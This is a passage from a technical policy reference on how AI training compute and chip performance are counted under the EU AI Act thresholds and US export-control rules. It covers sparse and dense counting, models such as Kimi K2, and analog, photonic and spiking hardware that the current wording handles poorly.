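If the developer adds or removes chips during training, it calculates the operations for each period and adds the results. If it uses different types of chip, it averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type.

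One of the annex's examples is a language model with one billion weights, which took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s, according to its published documentation. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds per hour gives 1.33 × 10^9 GPU-seconds, which is N × L. Multiplying that by the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second gives 1.32 × 10^24 operations. At 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.6 × 10^23, which the annex gives as 6.5 × 10^23. This is well above the threshold for a general-purpose model and well below the threshold for systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models.

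The 50% utilisation is an assumption. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for training language models between 20% and 60%, which would give between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 operations. The example's total of 6.5 × 10^23 is also doubtful. Under the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a model with one billion weights would need about 110 trillion tokens to reach it, while the largest training set among the annex's other examples has 36 trillion. The GPUs may have run far below half their peak, or some of the hours may have been spent on other work. Erben and colleagues note that the hardware method counts everything the chips do but can't separate one activity from another.

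The Commission accepts any estimate that is accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure, but providers must document their assumptions and uncertainties. A provider that reported 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold. Estimating to within 30% can be difficult even on familiar hardware. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates in which the hardware and architecture methods differed by a factor of about 1.4. They suggest combining the two results with a harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the smaller number.

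### Equal counts at every precision

The guidelines tell providers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". A 4-bit multiplication therefore counts the same as a 16-bit one, whereas in TPP, the export-control score, it counts a quarter as much. Developers still need to know the format because H must be the chip's peak speed in that format. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 bits, so if the developer in the annex's example had used 8-bit numbers for the same 370,000 hours at the same utilisation, the total would have doubled to 1.3 × 10^24. The total does not measure whether low-precision operations contribute as much to a model's capabilities.

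The rule makes analog machines easier to count in one respect, because its total ignores precision. The flash chip's weights have no exact bit length, which would be a problem when calculating TPP.

Erben and colleagues also recommend equal counting, but they depart from it for BitNet, a type of language model with 1-bit weights. One 16-bit multiplication and one 16-bit addition together use about 7.66 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the BitNet equivalent uses 0.20. They divide the first figure by the second and conclude that BitNet needs 38.3 times less computation, which lowers their estimate from six operations per weight per token to 0.16. By that method, training that would normally count as 10^26 operations would count as 2.6 × 10^24, below even the EU threshold.

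This calculation measures energy, but an addition counts as one operation regardless of how much energy it uses. The footnote that derives the figure describes it as an estimate for running BitNet, not for training it. The Commission didn't adopt the method in its guidelines, which would have given the most efficient machines the lowest counts. If Microsoft's larger analog optical computer proved as efficient as projected, an energy conversion would cut its reported training compute more than a hundredfold, regardless of the model's capability.

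### The formula on an analog machine

Analog machines have so far trained only tiny networks, so no developer has had to apply the formula to an analog machine for a regulator. But we can still see which values would be missing.

The IBM and Micron flash chip comes close to having all of these quantities. An inspector can count the chips for N and time the work for L. Its designers give a peak of 2.92 trillion operations per second for H. None of these operations is floating-point, and half are the additions on the shared wires, but an inspector could agree to count them all and do the same for every chip of this type.

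Utilisation (U) is less clear. Each array on the chip holds 512 by 256 weights. A layer of 300 by 200 weights would fill only 46% of an array, but the array would take as long to produce an answer as if it were full. Utilisation could therefore be 46%, based on the share of the array filled, or 100%, based on the time it is busy. GPU engineers face a similar choice, since monitoring software may report how often a chip is busy rather than how much of its peak performance it achieves. Erben and colleagues measure utilisation by comparing the tokens processed per second with the theoretical maximum, and a regulator could specify the same method for analog arrays.

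H has no definite value for Microsoft's analog optical computer. The machine holds 256 weights, so sending the signal through them once counts as 512 operations at the usual two per weight. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds, so the machine performs 25.6 billion operations per second. But a usable answer takes several rounds and a long sampling period, about 6,580 nanoseconds in all. If that whole process counts as one multiplication by the weights, the rate is only 78 million operations per second.

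The first figure is about 330 times the second, though both describe the same machine doing the same work. A digital computer simulating the process would perform each round as a separate calculation, which is a reason to use the higher figure. A customer who only wants the answer has good reason to prefer the lower one. The 30% margin doesn't help in choosing between them, because it applies only if there is a correct total to estimate.

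The operation count for a system that combines analog and digital hardware could be precise but misleading. Suppose analog chips do the forward pass and GPUs do the backward pass. If the developer counts only the GPUs' work, about two-thirds of the total, a training run of 1.4 × 10^26 operations is counted as 9.3 × 10^25, below the American threshold. If analog chips do all the matrix multiplications, almost nothing is left to count. Erben and colleagues advise developers they can ignore the remaining steps, such as adding two lists of numbers, because these are a very small part of the total. That advice is sound for a GPU, but on a hybrid machine those steps could be the only digital operations.

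### Counting from the model, or designating it directly

The Commission can fairly reply to much of this that providers may choose any method. Its alternative, the architecture-based approach, multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. A provider can work out both from the network's design, without knowing the hardware's speed. The total is the same whether the computation runs on a GPU, a flash chip or a photonic core. The approach would also count the operations in the analog part of a hybrid system.

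This solves the measurement problem for any machine that trains a conventional network in distinct forward and backward passes. According to the annex, essentially all general-purpose models, or potential ones, are trained this way today. The approach would not help with a network designed around a continuous physical process, because nobody could count the passes. Networks that skip operations raise other difficulties.

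The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without relying on the operation count. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a model it suspects of meeting the conditions for that designation. The alert allows the Commission to demand information from the provider. The European Commission lists compute measurement among the panel's areas of expertise. A model below the lower threshold of 10^23 operations still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can perform a wide range of tasks well.

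California's definition has no such alternative, so a model that has not passed 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, whatever it can do. Uncertainty about how to count operations would therefore weaken the state laws more than the EU Act, even though the wording of the state laws covers more kinds of arithmetic.

### Possible changes to the EU threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act provides for updates to the threshold as technology develops. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, while experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers'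 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

The "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, does not appear to have changed the threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives that figure and lists no amendment to it. It also gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, probably in error, since the Commission issued guidelines with the same content on 18 July 2025.

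*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported no revision in late November. It described an open letter from civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who want the EU to check the compute use that providers declare. Erben and colleagues suggest that such checks draw on utilisation logs and the manufacturer's peak-speed figure. For an analog machine, inspectors would first have to agree with the manufacturer on what that figure means.

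## Dense and sparse counting

Counting operations from a network's design gives the same total on every machine only if every machine does the same arithmetic. A chip that skips multiplications by zero does less arithmetic, and many of the largest language models use only a small share of their weights on any one token. A regulator could count the operations the hardware performed, or it could use the dense-equivalent count, which is the number the hardware would have performed if it had processed every weight. For the language model Kimi K2, the dense-equivalent count is 31 times higher, and only that count exceeds the EU threshold.

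### Zeros, inactive experts and silent neurons

Engineers use "sparsity" for several things. In the simplest case, some of the weights or inputs are zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the running sum, but most hardware does it anyway. Many accelerators contain systolic arrays, which are grids of small calculating units. *SPSA* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) attributes their poor efficiency on sparse matrices to these unnecessary operations. Passing one token through a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns takes such a grid 134 million operations, even if half the weights are zero. A chip that skipped the zeros would need 67 million. The number of operations therefore depends on the chip, even though the network and its answers are the same.

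A chip can skip zeros only if their positions are specified. Nvidia uses the 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The software stores the other two along with their positions, and the GPU multiplies only those. This halves the time the GPU takes to process the matrix, so Nvidia advertises the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, twice the dense figure of 989 trillion. The circuits multiply at the same speed in both cases, but the higher figure includes the skipped multiplications, so it is already a dense-equivalent figure.

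In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of small subnetworks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The other experts' weights are not zero, but the token never passes through them. A batch contains millions of tokens, so nearly every expert receives some of them and training changes all the weights. Each token still needs only a small share of the operations. The model's design determines that share, so the operation count is much the same on any chip.

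A spiking network is sparse because most of its neurons are silent at any moment, and a chip such as Loihi 2 does no further work for the silent ones. If 8,192 neurons feed a layer of the same size and 10% fire in each time step, the chip handles 6.7 million connections per step instead of 67 million. If each message shows only that a neuron fired, the receiving core adds the weight without multiplying, which takes one operation instead of two. The total over four time steps is then 27 million operations. The dense-equivalent count is 134 million if the regulator compares the network with a conventional layer that runs once, or 537 million if all four steps count. Nobody can calculate the 27 million from the network's design alone, because the data determine which neurons fire.

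For training, this gap is still mostly theoretical. Developers usually train spiking networks on GPUs, which calculate the silent neurons along with the rest.

| What is sparse | What determines the saving | Operations performed, compared with the dense-equivalent count |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros, on a chip that processes them | There is no saving | The same |
| Zeros, on a chip that skips them | The position of the zeros and the design of the chip | Lower (half, for the 2:4 pattern) |
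| Experts in a mixture-of-experts model | The number of experts the router picks for each token | Much lower on any chip |
| Neurons in a spiking network | The data | Lower on a spiking chip, usually the same on a GPU |

### The formula C = 6 × P × D

The European Commission offers a shortcut for estimating the training compute (C) of certain models in the annex to its guidelines: C ≈ 6 × P × D. P is the total number of parameters (nearly all of them weights) and D is the number of training tokens.

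The six comes from three matrix multiplications. Graphcore, a British maker of AI chips, lists them in its software documentation:

- The forward pass multiplies the weights by the layer's inputs to get its outputs.
- The backward pass multiplies the weights by the error in the outputs, which gives the error to hand back to the previous layer.
- The backward pass also multiplies the error by the original inputs, which shows how much to adjust each weight.

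Each of the three multiplications takes one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, per weight per token, for a total of six. If a developer freezes some weights during fine-tuning, the chip can skip the third multiplication for those weights, so Erben and colleagues count four operations for each.

The same breakdown shows that when some weights are zero, the operation count for a training run depends on the chip. If half the weights are zero, a chip that can't skip zeros performs six operations per weight, while one that skips them everywhere performs three. A chip that can skip zeros only in the numbers it reads performs four. It has to do the third multiplication in full, because that multiplication combines two dense matrices and the zeros affect only which results the chip needs.

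The Commission limits the shortcut to "some dense" large language models based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A footnote explains that "large" means having significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context, the text that the model considers at once. The condition is meant to exclude models in which attention, the step that compares each token with the others, makes up much of the computation. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. As written, though, the condition excludes practically nothing. For a context of 131,000 tokens, the threshold is about 11,000 parameters, and the smallest model in the annex has 600 million. The Commission probably meant the network's width rather than the number of parameters. The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, typically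 several thousand.

The slip matters little for now, because attention usually adds only a small amount. Erben and colleagues checked the shortcut against a fuller calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense Meta model with 405 billion weights. The shortcut gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from the fuller calculation. Only about 5% of that training used very long texts. If developers began to train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues would switch to a more detailed formula. They also warn that the shortcut undercounts networks that use the same weight many times. An image network, for example, may apply the same weights to every part of a picture, so six operations per weight would be far too few.

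For a model outside the shortcut's scope, the Commission's general rule uses the "total number of operations performed in a full pass". A mixture-of-experts model is not dense, and the hardware performs no operations for experts that a token isn't routed to. This suggests counting only the active weights, meaning those used to process a given token. But the Commission doesn't mention mixture-of-experts models in the annex or identify any of its worked examples as one.

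### Kimi K2 counted both ways

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, and its pre-training, the main stage of training, used 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2.5*, a web page about a successor built on the same network, lists 384 experts. A router sends each token to eight of them, and one shared expert processes every token. Each token uses about 2% of the routed experts. The active share of all weights is slightly higher, at about 3%, because the shared expert and parts such as attention always run.

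With total parameters, the formula gives 6 × 1 trillion × 15.5 trillion, or 9.3 × 10^25 operations. With active parameters, it gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3.0 × 10^24. The first figure is more than nine times the EU threshold of 10^25, and the second is less than a third of it. This difference is much larger than the Commission's 30% margin of error.

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes a newer example from South Korea, which is part of a national effort to build "sovereign" AI.

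| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | 6 × total × tokens | 6 × active × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 9.3 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

Both developers would have to notify the Commission under the first count if they offered the models in the EU, because the law would presume systemic risk. Neither would have to under the second, unless later training added a great deal of compute. Kimi K2's post-training included reinforcement learning and a large system for generating synthetic data, and the Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Generating text takes only forward passes, which use two operations per active weight for each token. If a model of Kimi K2's size wrote the data, it would have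 to generate about 110 trillion tokens, seven times the pre-training data, to bring the total to 10^25. Reinforcement learning would close some of the gap, but the summary of the technical report doesn't give the compute used for it.

The choice of counting method also affects successor models, because the Commission includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that a provider builds on. Kimi K2.5's total therefore starts at 3.0 × 10^24 operations under sparse counting, or 9.3 × 10^25 under dense counting.

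American state laws set the threshold at 10^26. Kimi K2's pre-training falls below it on both counts, but by only 7% when all parameters are included. With twice as much training data, the dense-equivalent count would have been 1.9 × 10^26 and the active count only 6.0 × 10^24. California's statute has no counterpart to the Commission's annex, so a developer whose two counts fell on opposite sides of the threshold would have to rely on the words "computing power" and "operations".

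Compute calculated from active parameters describes the work done in training Kimi K2. Suppose the GPUs ran at 35% of their peak by that count. Counting total parameters instead would put them at more than 1,000% of their peak. That is impossible, so the larger figure cannot be a count of the operations performed.

### The dense-matrix note in the chip rules

Export officials face the same choice when they score a chip. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that exporters could calculate a chip's speed in several ways and that its 2022 notes were inadequate for a consistent reading. It rewrote the technical notes to entry 3A090, the main chip control. Under Technical Note 3, if a chip can "provide processing of both sparse and dense matrices", its TPP is the value for dense matrices.

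The H100 therefore scores about 15,800 instead of 31,700. The convention also affects the threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP introduced in November 2026. That threshold is reported to equal about 750 H100s, which matches the dense score; with the sparse score, it would equal about 380. In CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the regulations, licence applicants still have to consult the technical notes to 3A090 when they add up TPP.

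The dense figure is a sensible choice for Nvidia's chips. It corresponds to the multiplications the circuits can perform, and a customer can reach it even if the weights don't fit the 2:4 pattern.

The note does not mention chips that process only sparse matrices. Technical Note 2 would then seem to apply. It sets the speed at the theoretical maximum, which is assumed to be "the highest value the manufacturer claims". Suppose a chip performs 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second and accepts weights only in the 2:4 pattern. If the manufacturer advertises the dense-equivalent speed of 300 trillion, the chip scores 4,800 and reaches the main control threshold. If the manufacturer adds a dense mode that runs at 150 trillion, Note 3 applies and the score falls to 2,400, even though the chip can now do more.

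The manufacturer of the sparse-only chip could object that TPP measures multiply-accumulate computations and that a skipped multiplication is not a computation. This reading of the definition is reasonable and would also give 2,400. But the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to assume the highest advertised value, so the score would partly depend on how the manufacturer counts operations in its advertising.

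A larger problem arises if the dense mode is very slow. A designer could devote nearly all of a chip to matrices that are 90% zeros and include a basic dense mode that runs at 50 trillion operations per second. The chip's TPP would be 800, however fast it ran on sparse work. The threat to the purpose of the controls depends on whether developers can train strong models with mostly zero weights. If they can, a note that is fair for an H100 would fail to cover a more important chip.

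### A sparse peak speed in a training estimate

The advertised speed can also distort a training-compute estimate. The Commission's hardware-based formula includes a chip's peak speed, but the guidelines do not specify whether to use the dense or the sparse peak. Their worked example for the H100 uses the dense value, but a provider who sees the sparse figure first could easily use it instead.

That example comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 operations at 50% utilisation. Using the sparse peak with the same utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^24, although the GPUs did the same work. A chip running at 50% of its dense peak is running at only 25% of its sparse peak, so a provider that uses the sparse peak has to halve the utilisation.

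Near a threshold, the error could change a developer's legal duties. A run of 7 × 10^24 operations would appear as 1.4 × 10^25 and trigger the EU's presumption of systemic risk. If the developer instead measures utilisation against the sparse peak but multiplies it by the dense one, the estimate is half the true figure. A run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations would then appear as 8 × 10^24, below the threshold.

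Erben and colleagues give ambiguous advice for developers who do train with the 2:4 pattern. They want to count only operations on non-zero weights, and they recommend that the hardware method "substitute the according peak FLOP performance". If that means the advertised sparse speed, the method will give twice the intended total, because that speed includes the skipped multiplications. The dense peak gives the right total if the developer measures utilisation by the multiplications actually performed. Elsewhere, they suggest adjusting utilisation instead. Either correction can work, but a developer who applied both could also be wrong by a factor of two.

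### Which operations to count

Erben and colleagues count active parameters in mixture-of-experts models and non-zero parameters in the 2:4 pattern. Two of the four researchers, Jaime Sevilla and Lennart Heim, also contributed to a 2022 guide to estimating training compute published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. The study by Erben and colleagues draws on both the guide and the database, so its approach is probably close to Epoch AI's. It also builds on guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Erben and colleagues describe this guidance as a consensus among several leading developers.

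There is a serious case for the dense-equivalent count. Inactive experts take up memory, and Moonshot AI would have had no reason to store Kimi K2's trillion weights if a dense model with 32 billion did just as well. Yet a 32-billion-weight dense model trained on the same data would have the same active count. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes A.X K2 as competitive with leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, even though its active count is less than a fifth of the EU threshold. If lawmakers chose 10^25 with dense models in mind, counting operations performed will leave out some models they probably meant to cover. A dense-equivalent count also gives the same result whether or not the chip skips zeros.

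However, the dense-equivalent count is easy to inflate. If Moonshot AI had doubled the number of experts to 768 and still sent each token to eight, the count would have nearly doubled while the number of operations barely changed. The model might have improved somewhat, but there is no reason to expect it to have improved as much as a dense model would with twice the training compute. The count would also be hard to check, since electricity use, rental bills and GPU logs all reflect the operations the chips performed.

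Some networks have no clear dense equivalent. A spiking network with a million neurons, each connected to a thousand others, has a billion weights. A matrix with a place for every possible connection would have a trillion entries, 999 billion of them zero. A regulator who counted the whole matrix would get a total a thousand times higher by including connections that the designers never made. Counting only the connections that exist would avoid this, but it would still ignore how often the neurons fire.

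For mixture-of-experts models, counting the operations performed is better. It fits the wording of the laws and the Commission's general rule, and the count hardly depends on the chip. If it misses capable models, the Commission can lower the threshold or designate those models directly, without treating Kimi K2 as though its developers had done 31 times as much computation as they did.

Zeros need a different convention, because if developers counted the operations performed, they could lower their totals by buying chips that skip zeros. Erben and colleagues propose counting only non-zero weights on every machine, which would give identical networks identical totals. But on a chip that processes zeros, the hardware logs could show twice as many operations as the developer reported. To tell an honest report from a false one, inspectors would need to know how many weights were zero, and when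 during training.

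## Chip performance scores and the word "digital"

An inspector can ask a developer how many weights were zero during training, but a customs officer with a boxed chip cannot, so export controls rely on a score that exporters can calculate from the manufacturer's data sheet. The United States has defined the score in two ways since 2022. The first definition covered analog, photonic and spiking chips by name, while the second covers chips with "digital processing units".

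### The 2022 text

The score belongs to entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods that may need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, set the original threshold at 4,800 for chips that also had a fast connection to other chips. A chip could reach 4,800 in four ways:

- Paragraph a.1 covered digital processors that execute machine instructions, such as GPUs. Exporters multiplied their speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by the bit length.
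- Paragraph a.2 covered other digital "primitive computational units", with the same calculation.
- Paragraph a.3 covered "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" units. Exporters multiplied their TOPS by 8.
- Paragraph a.4 covered any combination of these whose scores added up to 4,800.

The primitive computational unit was an attempt to describe a calculating element without tying it to one technology. It has "zero or more modifiable weights", takes one or more inputs and produces one or more outputs, each of which can be an analog signal or a digital number. BIS's examples include artificial neurons, spiking units, photonic units, units with analog memory, and memristors, which are components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. This wording passes the scope test easily because it fits every type of machine this reference has described.

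In a note, BIS also told exporters to count 2N-1 operations whenever a unit updates an output based on N inputs. This formula suits matrix multiplication. To combine 256 inputs, a unit performs 256 multiplications, one for each input and its weight, and 255 additions to sum the products. The total is 511, or 2 × 256 - 1. But the note adds that each modifiable weight "counts as an input", so the unit has 512 inputs and the formula gives 1,023 operations, about twice as many as the unit performs.

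The factor of 8 stood in for a bit length, which an analog signal doesn't have. It was only approximate, since the weights are accurate to between 3 and 4 bits in the IBM and Micron flash chip and to 9 bits in Microsoft's analog optical computer. With a fixed factor, exporters and officials didn't have to argue about such differences.

The 2022 text clearly covered Microsoft's machine but did not settle how to measure its speed, because it did not define when an output counts as "updated". An exporter could still count either every round of the signal or only finished answers.

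### Why BIS rewrote the entry

In its revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) responded to 43 public comments on the 2022 controls. One commenter pointed out that TOPS depended on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry did not use consistently. Another worried that the phrase "bit-manipulation operations" could describe almost any data processing, including the work of a network switch. A third asked about programmable chips, which have no calculating capability until someone configures them.

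BIS agreed that the TOPS calculation was ambiguous. It considered publishing a practical guide with its technical advisory committee, but decided that simplifying the entry would be better.

The old text was ambiguous even for ordinary digital hardware. A multiply-accumulate unit calculates A × B + C, which has three inputs, so the 2N-1 formula gives five operations where engineers count two. Exporters also had to use the bit length of the longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running sum in 32 bits, so a literal reader could use 32 and double the score. BIS's own example used the ordinary figures, with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second giving a score of 4,800.

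None of the comments on 3A090 that BIS summarised objected to covering analog chips, and BIS did not mention analog chips when it explained the new wording. It probably dropped them as a side effect of simplifying the calculation. BIS may have had another reason that it did not publish, but its stated reason did not require the word "digital", because the agency could have defined an operation as half a multiply-accumulate and kept the analog paragraph.

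### Total processing performance

The 2023 rule replaced the old calculation with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 converts these to operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is now that of the longest input to the multiplication, so a 32-bit running sum no longer affects it. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

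Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. It performs 989.5 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832.

The 2023 version of the entry has four thresholds, some of which also use performance density, the TPP divided by the chip area that the rule counts:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
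|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

Paragraph b was only a reserved heading in 2022. The data-centre chips it came to cover qualified for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), under which an exporter shipping to China notifies BIS and waits 25 days in case BIS objects. The entry does not apply to chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

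The H200's TPP is more than three times the main threshold. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security also used TPP in a rule allowing case-by-case review of applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory bandwidth. The bureau named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD rates the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, just below the limit.

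For these chips, TPP passes the measurement test because two exporters with the same data sheet should get the same number. The commenters had asked for this improvement, and a proposal to restore the 2022 text would have to preserve it.

### An analog array under both texts

Suppose an analog chip contains arrays with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, and each array updates its outputs 10 million times a second. Each output depends on 256 inputs and 256 weights, so N is 512 on the literal reading of the 2022 text, and each output takes 1,023 operations per update. An array therefore performs 1,023 × 256, or 261,888, operations per update. At 10 million updates per second, that is about 2.62 TOPS, and multiplying by 8 gives a score of 20.95.

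By the ordinary convention, the array performs 256 × 256 multiply-accumulates per update. Counting each as two operations gives 131,072 operations per update and about 1.31 TOPS. Multiplying the TOPS figure by 8 gives a score of 10.49.

| Method | Operations per update | Score per array | Arrays needed to reach 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 text, read literally | 261,888 | 20.95 | About 230 |
| Ordinary multiply-accumulate count, times 8 | 131,072 | 10.49 | About 458 |
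| 2023 text, for a chip with no digital processing unit | Not applicable | None | No number is enough |

BIS may have meant to count each weight and its input as one, which would bring the 2022 result close to the ordinary one, but an exporter whose chip had 300 arrays would have needed to know whether it did. The manufacturer's brochure could add to the confusion, because exporters had to assume the highest speed listed there, which would probably be based on the ordinary count.

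The hypothetical chip's 458 arrays would hold about 30 million weights, fewer than the 76 million on the largest earlier chip in the IBM and Micron comparison. They would perform about 600 trillion operations per second. If they were as efficient as the IBM and Micron chip, they would use about 143 watts, a fifth of what an H100 uses. However, nobody has shown that so many arrays can run together at this speed, and fast arithmetic on 30 million weights is of limited use for a large language model.

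Existing analog processors score much lower. Lightmatter's Envise, at 65.5 trillion operations per second, would score about 520 with the ordinary count and 1,050 with the literal one. The IBM and Micron chip would score 23 or 47. BIS therefore does not seem to have released any existing analog chip from control when it changed the text, but it removed coverage that might be needed later.

### The wording since 2023

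BIS has amended the entry several times since then, but the known changes concern other matters. It corrected the table that shows which exports need a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) and extended a deadline for chip designers who want approved status (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The January 2026 rule renumbers the technical notes and defines TPP in Note 2 instead of Note 1, but it uses the same score.

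Holland & Knight say the November 2026 rule adds licence requirements for items in 3A090 and related entries, including for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Their summary mentions no new definition of the chips, so the phrase "digital processing units" is very likely still in force.

That rule also extends the effects of the wording from single chips to data centres. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP applies to data centres that receive items from 3A090 (except memory chips) and related entries. A chip outside the entry does not trigger the requirement, and if its TPP is zero or undefined, it presumably adds nothing to the total either. In that case, an operator could serve Chinese customers with any number of purely analog accelerators without approaching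 the threshold.

### Other entries that might cover an analog chip

A chip that 3A090 doesn't cover may still fall under another entry on the control list. The most certain one is 3A991.p, a broader entry for less sensitive chips. It applies to chips that perform at least 8 TOPS, counted as multiply-accumulates, and it doesn't use the word "digital". Envise would far exceed that threshold. But 3A991.p is an anti-terrorism control, so exports normally require a licence for countries such as Iran and North Korea, and not for China unless the buyer or the intended use triggers another rule.

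Two older entries have more potential. Paragraph 3A001.a.9 covers "neural network integrated circuits", and 4A004 covers "neural computers" and "optical computers", along with components specially designed for them. Both are national-security entries, so exports to China generally require a licence, and neither sets a minimum speed for these items.

The wording of 3A001.a.9 seems to cover chips built for neural networks, whether analog or digital. If BIS applied the paragraph that broadly, it would have had much less need to create 3A090 for AI accelerators. An exporter could reasonably argue that the paragraph has a narrower meaning, and an official could reply that its wording contains no such limit.

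The definitions for 4A004 are more specific. A neural computer must imitate neurons and have hardware that can change the weights and number of its connections "based on previous data". Nokia's photonic chip, which adjusts its own weights in training, may meet that description. The IBM and Micron chip probably doesn't, because its weights stay fixed while it runs. An optical computer must represent data with light and have logic elements based on "directly coupled optical devices". Envise converts its results to electrical signals between steps, so its optical parts may not count as directly coupled. A device that passes light through several printed layers fits this definition better, although it is far less capable.

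The entry for computers that contain advanced chips, 4A090, does not solve the problem. In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that "computers" in this entry included analog and hybrid ones, but the entry covered only computers with a chip that exceeded the limit in 3A090. An analog computer with an H100 would need a licence because of the H100. BIS also told commenters that 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers, which might exclude an optical machine that solves only one kind of problem.

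A purely analog chip may still be subject to export controls. Its status would depend on old phrases that have no performance threshold, and officials have not publicly explained how those phrases fit with the newer entry. A small laboratory device could need a licence while a powerful analog accelerator did not.

### Chips that are only partly digital

Most analog accelerators also need digital circuits. The entry covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" with a TPP above the threshold. Suppose the photonic part of a chip performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit inputs, and the digital part performs 10 trillion on 16-bit inputs. The photonic part would contribute 4,800 to the chip's TPP and the digital part 160.

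Under the 2022 text, the exporter would have added the two and reached 4,960. The 2023 text allows two plausible answers. The score is 160 if only the digital processing units count. It is 4,960 if a single digital unit brings the chip under the entry and the exporter must then count every processing unit on it.

The wording of the entry supports the lower score, because it applies the TPP requirement to the digital units. The definition of TPP supports the higher score, because exporters add up TPP over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". BIS could also cite its list of covered chips, which includes "in-memory processors", but the list does not show that analog ones count, since some in-memory processors are fully digital.

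The narrow reading seems more natural, because under the broad reading a trivial digital unit would decide whether the same photonic part is uncontrolled or fully controlled. But the broad reading better fits the rule's purpose, so a cautious exporter would ask BIS before shipping.

If the broad reading prevailed, a manufacturer might move the digital part to a separate chip. That might not work if both chips were in one package, because 3A090 refers exporters to a note in 3A001 for examples of integrated circuits, and the note lists multichip and optical circuits. Two chips in separate packages would be harder to treat as one integrated circuit.

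TPP uses the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication, which would make the analog part easier to measure than it first appears. On the IBM and Micron chip, the longest input is probably the 8-bit digital one, so the uncertain precision of the weights would not affect the score. Microsoft's optical computer would be harder to measure because its signal stays analog from one round to the next.

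Some digital chips also fit the formula poorly. A manufacturer could build one that only adds and subtracts, which is enough for the matrix steps in the language model that Abreu and colleagues ran on Loihi 2. The chip would pass the scope test because its processing units are digital, but the manufacturer could claim that it performs no multiply-accumulates and so has a TPP of zero. BIS could answer that adding a number is the same as multiplying it by one and then adding the result. That is a good answer, but it requires officials to judge a circuit by what it achieves instead of how it works. An analog manufacturer would quickly notice that the word "digital" in the scope test describes how a circuit works.

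### CPUs above the threshold

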